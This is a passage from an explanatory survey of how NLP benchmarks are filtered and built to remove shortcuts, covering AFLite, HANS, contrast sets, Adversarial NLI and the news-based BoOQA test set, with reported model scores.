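AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes items instead of rewriting them. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues developed it in *WINOGRANDE* (2019) for a large set of pronoun puzzles. In a classic puzzle of this kind, the reader has to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

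Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions in pairs. To make them vary their topics, the researchers had them use a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 passed. These checks included looking for answers that simple word association gives away, but a reader who sees one question at a time can't notice patterns that run through thousands of them. AFLite looks for those patterns in five steps:

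1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discard them. Use the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Train a linear classifier, which can only weight and add up those numbers, on a random 10,000 questions. Have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times, with a new random subset each time.
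3. Give each question a score, counting only the rounds in which it was outside the training subset: score = correct predictions / all predictions.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining questions. Stop when a pass deletes fewer than 500, or when fewer than 10,000 are left.

Suppose a question is outside the training subset in 40 of the 64 rounds, and the classifiers get it right in 34 of those. Its score is 34/40 = 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so AFLite deletes it unless 500 others score higher in the same pass. In that case it stays until the next pass, when its score may be lower because AFLite has deleted some of the questions from which the classifiers learned the pattern. A question that the classifiers get right in only 28 of 40 rounds scores 0.70 and stays.

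The embeddings never change and linear classifiers are quick to train, so AFLite avoids retraining a large model in every pass, as HellaSwag's filter had to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out what the procedure approximates. They define the bias of a set S as the accuracy one should expect from a classifier that trains on part of S and predicts the rest. If every subset of a given size is equally likely to be the held-out part, this equals the average of the item scores:

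bias(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ score(i)

An ideal filter would find the least biased subset with at least n items. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite repeatedly deletes the items that contribute most to the bias.

Le Bras and colleagues also tried AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which patterns were artefacts. The true rule was too complex for a linear classifier, but they added features that gave away the answer for 75% of the points. On the easiest version of the data, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, which is about chance. The accuracy of a more flexible model, which could learn the true rule, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. On the hardest version, the flexible model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 70.7%, so AFLite can also make the intended task harder.

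AFLite left 12,282 WinoGrande questions. People answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly, and RoBERTa answered 79.1% correctly. For that result, RoBERTa's training data included about 31,000 questions that AFLite had removed, which the researchers released for extra training.

### What filtering did to SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues then applied AFLite to existing datasets. With RoBERTa embeddings, it cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The table compares accuracy on the full dataset, the filtered dataset, and a random subset of the same size as the filtered one.

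| | Full SNLI (%) | Random 92,000 items (%) | Filtered SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| ESIM with ELMo, an older model | 88.7 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains only about 4 points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. The hypothesis-only score also fell sharply, although AFLite has no special rule for that shortcut. It's hard to say how much of the shortcut survived, because filtering also left many more neutral items than contradictions, which raises the score a model can get by always answering "neutral".

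A lower score is weak evidence that AFLite removed shortcuts, since deleting any items that models find easy would lower their scores. Better evidence comes from training a model on the filtered data and testing it on data from another source. Le Bras and colleagues did this with a milder filter that kept 182,000 items. One test was HANS, which includes hypotheses that repeat consecutive words from the premise but don't follow from it. RoBERTa got 46.3% of these right after training on filtered SNLI, 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, and 19.6% after training on a random 182,000 items. On two other tests, filtering changed the score by less than 3 points in every category.

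The results were less favourable for images. An image classifier trained on the 40% of the ImageNet photo collection that AFLite kept scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photos. It scored 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on the whole collection. The filtered subset was therefore better for training than a random one of the same size, but the deleted photos were still useful.

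People's accuracy on SNLI also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete items that are simply easy. Some of the items it kept have doubtful labels. One premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment.

### How long the filtered sets stayed hard

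These results belong to the period from 2018 to 2020. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, collected later scores and described the pattern as an arms race between datasets and models:

| Set | Adversary model | Early model score (%) | People (%) | Model score by 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Four small style classifiers | 59 | 88 | 86 |
| HellaSwag | BERT | 47 | 96 | 93 |
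| WinoGrande | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings | 79 | 94 | 90 |

By 2022 models had little room left to improve on any of the three sets, and they have improved greatly since, so the sets no longer seriously challenge leading models. In 2019 Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that reaching human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor without better algorithms, but a model published in 2021 scored 93%.

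The later scores don't show that models acquired the common sense the sets were meant to test. Chandak and colleagues' choices-only model scored 87% on HellaSwag, far more than BERT scored when given the whole item. After the filtering, BERT could no longer detect the differences between human and machine writing, but a newer model could. Zellers and colleagues expected something like this and proposed rebuilding the dataset with the best current models whenever it was solved. That requires a language model whose mistakes are obvious to people but not to other models, which must be harder to find now that models write so well.

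### Pruning questions that need no video

AFLite's classifiers usually work from the whole item, so a high score may mean that the item contains a shortcut or that it is an easy example of the real task. Iterative Bias Pruning, which Brown and colleagues adapted from AFLite for image and video benchmarks, reduces this ambiguity by using a model that isn't given the image or video. It starts from the bias scores of their stress test, deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, rescores the rest, and repeats until it reaches a deletion limit or no score exceeds a threshold. Rescoring matters because deletions can change which answers are predictable and even create new patterns.

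Brown and colleagues built the cleaned benchmark they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with handwritten filters for each type of question rather than with this algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and they removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. The blind score of a video model fine-tuned on questions from the same templates fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

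Blind scores were bound to fall, because the filters targeted questions that a blind model could answer. The gap between the two scores is more informative, and Brown and colleagues compared it with the gap after deleting questions at random:

| How they chose the questions to delete | Share deleted | Score with video minus blind score |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 12.4 |
| At random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
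| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

Random deletion left the gap almost unchanged, so the wider gap depends on which questions were deleted. The algorithm widened the gap about half as much as the hand-written filters did. A version that deleted only 1,000 questions, without balancing question types, did not change the gap.

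The gap widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores and barely changed for those with the lowest, as we would expect if the low-scoring models had never learned the shortcuts. Pruning MMMU, where the stress test had found few shortcuts to learn, had no more effect than deleting the same number of questions at random.

Which questions are deleted also depends heavily on the probe. A language model selected 200 questions for deletion and a simpler statistical model selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. The hand-written filters changed the benchmark's content too, deleting 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present the filtered set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench. They did not rerun the stress test on it, so it may contain new patterns.

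### Cleaning a truthfulness benchmark

Filters can also target specific, visible clues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer for each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. They described every answer by six features: the number of negations, whether it opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length, and the variety of words. A simple classifier using only these features identified the correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the most useful clue.

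They measured this leakage by AUC, here the probability that the classifier rates a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. This differs from the normalised AUC used for predicate entailment. TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.715. Of 13 other benchmarks, HaluEval QA, a test of detecting made-up answers, leaked the most, with an AUC of 0.973. Its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones.

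The cleaning method, Audit-Prune, deletes the pair of answers that most reinforces the overall pattern, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. For example, if correct answers generally contain more negations, a pair reinforces the pattern when its correct answer does too. Audit-Prune then restores any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC above that limit. This left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs, but the comparison favours Audit-Prune because it works directly on the six features used to calculate the AUC.

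To test the effect of cleaning, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise true answers, using embeddings from nine language models. They tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was long, hedged and negated and the true one was a plain statement. Training on the cleaned set instead of the full one improved accuracy for eight of the nine, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Cleaning weakened the classifiers' dependence on surface clues but did not remove it. The classifier built on Llama 3.2, for example, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. On 131 naturally written pairs, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine.

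Some of the deleted clues may also have been legitimate. Many TruthfulQA questions suggest a false belief, so it makes sense that answers that begin by denying it are often right.

### The limits of balancing

Whether a clue like negation ought to predict the answer is a matter of dispute. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should. "Amazing" usually indicates a favourable film review, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader works out which. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one feature:

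p(label | feature) = 1 / number of labels

They also show why real datasets will not meet this condition. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer who thinks of a negative review containing "amazing" discards it with probability r and starts again. The share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is 50% if r is 0 and 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. It only makes smaller biases detectable, as their test statistic shows:

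z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p is the observed share, p₀ the unbiased share and n the number of times the word occurs. If p is 55% and p₀ is 50%, z is 1 for a word that occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, z is 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. In SNLI, even "for" and "to" are detectably linked to the neutral label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, while balancing everything removes the meaning as well. In their example, a training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the single words are perfectly balanced. But a model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To balance the pairs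 as well, "very good" would have to be negative half the time, and a model could no longer learn anything about English from the data. They argue that filtering against ever stronger models has the same result, since the surviving items are those in which the adversary can find no usable pattern. Some intermediate level of balancing may remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning, but nobody has shown that it exists or that a filter would find it.

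They also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. People leave most of the context unsaid, so understanding them requires default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would be worse at language understanding.

The case for filtering depends on what the data is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting film reviews should use the word "amazing", but they want to control for it when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion. Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation, and their argument against it is mainly about training data. For test sets, they recommend building larger ones. A test set doesn't have to teach a model anything, and a model can still learn an assumption about gifts elsewhere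 if the test set leaves it out.

On WinoGrande's filtered test questions, RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered pool. The filtered questions were therefore almost useless for training RoBERTa, although people could answer 94% of those in the test set. The unfiltered pool may have helped because RoBERTa learned something about pronouns from the deleted questions, or because the test questions still contain some of the same shortcuts.

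Even for a test set, a predictability score can't determine which correlations are illegitimate, so someone has to decide. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word wouldn't change the label, and can fail to correlate with it even when changing the word would. He concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from those that affect the label but don't determine it alone. In SNLI, for example, "cat" is irrelevant, while "not" often changes the right answer.

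AFLite makes no such distinction. It flagged a pair of WinoGrande questions about a monkey who loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as an artefact because a model can match the positive word with the thing the monkey loved, but a person would probably reason in much the same way.

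Deletion also can't supply the cases that a dataset lacks. Nearly every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, and Gardner and colleagues point out that a thorough filter would therefore effectively remove the word from the dataset. This would eliminate the shortcut, but the test could no longer show whether a model understands "nobody". Testing that requires writing new items in which the word appears with other labels.

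## Writing items to defeat a known heuristic or a running model

Where filtering leaves gaps, researchers can write new items designed to expose a model's weaknesses. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) uses template sentences to test whether models rely on a suspected rule of thumb. Contrast sets contain existing test items with small edits that change the right answer. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), crowd workers wrote hypotheses until a running model got one wrong. Models did badly on all three when the test sets first appeared, but a failure means something different in each case.

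### Template sentences against word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judge entailment by checking whether the words of the hypothesis already appear in the premise. They described three versions of this heuristic, each a special case of the one above it:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
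- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

All three inferences are wrong, but such rules work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for these negation cases and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

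For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The correct label is non-entailment, because it was the lawyer who ran. HANS combines neutral and contradiction under that label because it was often unclear which applied.

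The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd. Some templates depend on a verb's grammar, such as the ability of "believed" to introduce a whole clause. For these templates, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training set.

McCoy and colleagues then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment, but when it was non-entailment, most scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Because BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, the researchers attribute the failure largely to MNLI, which has too few items that require a model to apply that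 knowledge to inference.

This pattern is strong evidence that the models used the overlap heuristics. If the sentences had been too hard, the models would have made mistakes on both labels. The models' good scores on MNLI rule out the possibility that they always answered "entailment", which would produce the same pattern. People found HANS harder than MNLI too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with their mistakes spread evenly over the two labels, and three linguists averaged 97%. A model that passes HANS has avoided these heuristics but may still rely on others.

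### Small edits that change the answer

To make a contrast set, a writer edits ordinary test items just enough to change the right answer, leaving most of the wording, including any artefacts, in place. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents such sets for ten datasets, none of which is an NLI dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger later edited NLI premises in much the same way.

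One of the datasets is about the order of events. In the original sentence, a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so her selection came first. The edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order. A model that relies on the verbs, or on which event the sentence mentions first, will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

The paper's title refers to a model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that receive one answer from those that receive another. An ordinary test checks widely scattered points. A contrast set checks several points close to one test item x:

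C(x) = a sample of pairs (x′, y′) with distance(x, x′) < ε, usually with y′ ≠ y

The right answer is y for x and y′ for the edited item x′. In practice the distance has no formula, and an expert judges whether an edit is small enough. A model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and every edit right. The table shows six of the ten datasets, each with a model that was at or near the state of the art in 2020.

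| Dataset | Task | Original test set | Edited items | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Favourable or unfavourable film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports or opposes a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
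| UD English | Which word a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(The DROP scores are F1, which combines precision and recall. The other test scores are percentages correct.)

Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy, because the model has to be right more than once. If a set has one edit and the model's errors on the two versions are unrelated, consistency should be about the product of its accuracies on the two versions. For IMDb the product is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the measured 77.8%, so the consistency score adds little there. For UD English the product is 30%, well above the measured 17.3%, so the model tended to get one version wrong when it got the other right.

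The UD English sentences suggest why. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model favours one of the two words and almost never switches when the rest of the phrase changes. A similar parser had scored 95.7% on a standard test, where ambiguous phrases of this kind are too rare to affect the score much.

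The edits could also have made the items harder for everyone. To check this, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using edits that other members of the team had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same four datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 takes one expert about a week. Gardner and colleagues advise against testing a model while writing the edits, because the edits would then concentrate on that model's quirks.

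Failing an item in a contrast set shows that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place near that item. It doesn't show which cue caused the error, though sorting the edits by type can narrow this down. The DROP model scored 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. Passing proves less, because experts can't write every possible edit, and the model may fail on one they left out.

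### Writing against a running model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, let the model's mistakes decide which items to keep. Each round of collection went as follows:

1. A crowd worker sees a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The adversary model labels the pair at once, and the worker sees how probable it considers each label.
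3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree. The researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute.
5. After the round, the researchers train a stronger model on the old and new items and begin again with new passages.

In one item from the second round, the passage defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The correct label is contradiction, but the model chose entailment. Nearly all the words of the hypothesis occur in the passage, so the overlap heuristic might explain the mistake, but the item was not designed to distinguish that explanation from others. One of the three people who checked the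 item chose neutral.

| Round | Adversary model | Passages | Training items | Test items | Hypotheses confirmed as model errors (%) | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on round 1 as well | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on rounds 1 and 2 as well | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to articles | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

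The models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages alone, the share of confirmed errors fell to 6.9% in the third round, and workers needed an average of 7.4 tries to fool the model.

The test sets contain only hypotheses that the model misclassified, so BERT, the first adversary, scored 0% on round 1. In the later rounds, workers wrote against a RoBERTa model chosen at random from a group at each turn, so a single RoBERTa model did not necessarily fail on every item. Models trained in the same way as these adversaries still scored about 20% on the corresponding rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing, evidently because the workers had found weaknesses that the RoBERTa models shared. After training on all three rounds and older data, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on round 1, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. XLNet, a language model that had not served as an adversary, did slightly better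 overall with the same training data, scoring 67.6%, 50.7% and 48.3%.

ANLI's items were written to fool particular models, so when one of those models fails on them, this shows only that people can fool it. The failure doesn't show which heuristic the model used or how often it would fail on ordinary text, and comparing that model with others on these items puts it at a disadvantage. The items also test more than inference. An expert analysed 500 items from each round and found that over half of each set required outside facts or additional reasoning, such as knowing that Rwanda is landlocked.

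ANLI also has artefacts. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds after training on all the data, including ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, the model that was also given the passages scored less than 3 points higher. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the test sets are difficult. It also means that most of the full model's lead over chance could have come from clues in the hypotheses.

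A hypothesis-only model trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, no better than guessing. This makes sense because the first adversary was trained on SNLI and MNLI, so hypotheses whose labels could be guessed from the usual clues in those datasets would seldom have fooled it. ANLI is therefore extrinsic for a model trained only on those two datasets.

### How later models score

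*Lost in Inference* tested six base models in late 2024, three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family (the largest with 405 billion parameters) and three from Mistral. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on nearly every NLI set. One example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. With examples, the best models reached 80 to 90% on some of the older sets, but none exceeded 70% on round 3 of ANLI.

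To find out whether leaked test items had inflated such scores, the researchers looked for sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in both a test item and the pretraining data. The score on the whole test set was almost the same as the score on the items with little or no such overlap. However, they ran this check on two models they had trained from scratch for the purpose, not on the six public ones. The check is also weak for ANLI, because almost every item shared some text with the pretraining data, which left few clean items for comparison. HANS had almost no overlap, as one would expect of sentences generated from templates.

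More recent scores come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who also measured how well models cope when all the nouns are missing. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33%, so a model that drops from 80% to 50% keeps 36% of its above-chance performance.

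| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | ANLI accuracy, average of three rounds (%) | Kept without nouns, MNLI (%) | Kept without nouns, ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
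| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

(The RoBERTa row combines a small model trained on MNLI with the larger one that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI. The other models had no training specifically for these tasks. Grok 4.7 answered only 400 items per task.)

The best score has risen by more than 20 points since RoBERTa, but some of the newer models are barely ahead of it. This is partly because the newer models weren't trained on ANLI, and all but Grok 4.7 answered without reasoning first. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so 77.9% is not an upper limit.

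Round 3 remains the hardest. OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after a correction for its tendency to favour one answer. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on round 3, varying the number of solved examples. The models' best macro-F1 scores (the average F1 across the three labels) ranged from 50 to 67.

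Grok 4.7 did worse on MNLI than on ANLI, which was written to be harder. It can handle simple inferences, since it scored at least 94% on new items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made for the study. It may apply a stricter standard of entailment than MNLI's crowd workers did, in which case some of its errors on MNLI would be disagreements about the label.

The results without nouns suggest that the adversarial procedure removed many shortcuts. Every model that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Memorisation of MNLI does not seem to explain this difference, at least for OLMo. Its developers' public pretraining data contained the premises of 21% of the MNLI items and 72% of those in ANLI's first round, but few of the longer hypotheses from either. OLMo was no more robust on items whose premises appeared in that data than on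 the rest.

The new items make memorisation still less likely as an explanation. Language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses for Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others avoided its known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The researchers kept only items on which volunteers agreed with the intended label. When the nouns were removed, all eight models tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words such as "not", the order reversed for all seven models tested this way. With the full text, the models scored 93 to 98% on the items without clues. They could evidently draw the inference when no shortcut was available, although keeping only items with agreed labels favours easy ones.

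The kind of model that first failed on HANS still fails on it. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI again. It scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports almost the same overall score, and 9.5% on the pairs where lexical overlap points to the wrong answer. Training BERT to counter the shortcuts the method found raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, but results varied widely between training runs.

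Min and colleagues prompted GPT-4o without any examples, and it scored 82% on HANS. When they added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o more inclined to answer "non-entailment". A higher HANS score can therefore come from a new bias, and is more convincing if the model does equally well on ordinary items.

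Published scores for reasoning models on HANS and the original contrast sets are scarce. GPT-4o's result shows that near-total failure on HANS is not typical of newer models, but it is unclear how far the problems that contrast sets revealed have disappeared. Comparisons with the 2020 figures also need care, because the DROP questions that experts picked for editing may have been harder than the rest of the test set. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) tested models on the original versions of these questions, and scores were notably lower than models usually get on DROP. One possible reason is that 77% of these questions have numerical answers, compared with 61.6% in the full test set, and F1 gives no partial credit for a number. If the original questions were harder, comparing their edited versions with the full test set overstates the effect of the edits.

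### Training on adversarial items

Items written to expose a weakness can also serve as training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT then did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. BERT could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. It handled several of the missing ones correctly. But when all the passive premises in the added pairs were labelled non-entailment, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

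Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI data with ANLI in two training sets, one smaller and one larger, without changing the size of either. RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI's development sets rose by 9.4 to 27.5 points, while its scores on SNLI and MNLI changed by half a point at most. They also added ANLI to RoBERTa's full training data and tested the model on separate NLI stress tests. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by about 4 points on antonyms. It hardly changed on negation and word overlap, so training on ANLI did not make the model more robust in general.

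Later studies disagree about how far the benefit extends. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites Kaushik and colleagues, who found that training on adversarially collected data improved results on other adversarial sets but worsened them on data from different sources. It also cites Wallace and colleagues, who obtained better results by collecting data over many rounds. A few rounds may mostly record the weaknesses of one model, while a longer series, with the model retrained each time, would force the writers to cover more of the task.

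## Building an independent test set from news: BoOQA

*Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* introduced BoOQA (Boolean Open QA) to test directional entailment independently of LevyHolt, the usual training set for the task, which has its own artefacts. A program creates the hypotheses by extracting statements from news articles and using a dictionary to make false versions of them. It keeps the rest of the news coverage as evidence, from which the model has to judge which statements are true. This method needs neither a suspected heuristic, as HANS does, nor a running model to fool, as ANLI does.

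The design follows a similar set that McKenna, Guillou and colleagues (2021) built in *Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering* to test entailment graphs, networks that record which predicates entail which others. BoOQA's makers added several safeguards after finding that a model could tell the earlier set's true statements from its false ones without any evidence.

### From news articles to true statements

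The English version uses NewsCrawl, a collection of 7.8 million articles published between 2007 and 2017. The Chinese version uses 2.4 million articles from 2016. The program produces the true statements in five steps:

1. Sort the articles into separate windows of three days.
2. Run a parser over the articles to extract relation triples, each consisting of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (John, go to, IKEA).
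3. In each window, keep the pairs of participants that occur in at least 15 different articles and with at least 15 different predicates.
4. Keep the predicates that occur with at least 30 different pairs anywhere in the collection.
5. Take the triples that combine one of these pairs with one of these predicates as true statements.

The three-day window ties each statement to a time. Whether the Patriots won the Super Bowl depends on when one asks, so the same statement can be true in one window and false in another. A short window also groups several reports of the same event, which different journalists usually word differently.

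The threshold of 15 articles and 15 predicates is meant to make the true statements answerable. If only one article mentioned John and IKEA, no other article in the window could support what it reported. McKenna and colleagues had required only that a pair occur more than five times. The threshold of 30 pairs removes garbled predicates, since few parsing mistakes will recur with 30 different pairs.

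BoOQA leaves out statements with a single participant, such as "Biden was elected", because one name identifies an event less precisely than two. Such statements made up half of the earlier set.

### From "goes to" to "drives to"

To make false statements, McKenna and colleagues replaced the predicate of a true statement with a narrower one from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones. A narrower verb describes a particular way of doing what the broader verb describes. *Renovating the Verb Hierarchy of English Wordnet* (McCrae, 2025) gives a test for such links: "if someone nibbles something, then someone must also eat something". The reverse doesn't hold, because people can eat without nibbling. The new statement is therefore closely related to the true one but does not follow from it. McKenna and colleagues rejected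 random predicates because they produce statements like "Google detonates YouTube", which a model can dismiss because nothing in the news about the two companies resembles it.

BoOQA's makers give the example of turning "John goes to IKEA" into "John drives to IKEA". If John were famous enough to appear with IKEA in 15 articles in three days, the program would proceed as follows:

1. An article in the window reports that John went to IKEA. "Go to" occurs with far more than 30 pairs in the collection, so "John goes to IKEA" becomes a true statement.
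2. The program looks up "go" in the sense of travelling. In Open English Wordnet (2024), a recent edition of the database, "drive" is one of the narrower terms, defined as "travel or be transported in a vehicle".
3. Substituting the narrower term gives the candidate "John drives to IKEA".
4. The program checks that "drive to" occurs with at least 30 different pairs somewhere in the collection, as it did for "go to".
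5. It checks that no article in the window reports John driving to IKEA. If none does, the candidate becomes a false statement.

The program tries such replacements for every part of a predicate, including phrases within it. It can turn "play game with" into "foul game with" or "play practice game with". If the first never occurs in the collection, the program discards it. It keeps the second if the phrase is common enough and absent from the window. Replacing only the verb would have favoured short, simple predicates. Being able to replace any part matters most in Chinese, which does not mark the boundaries between words.

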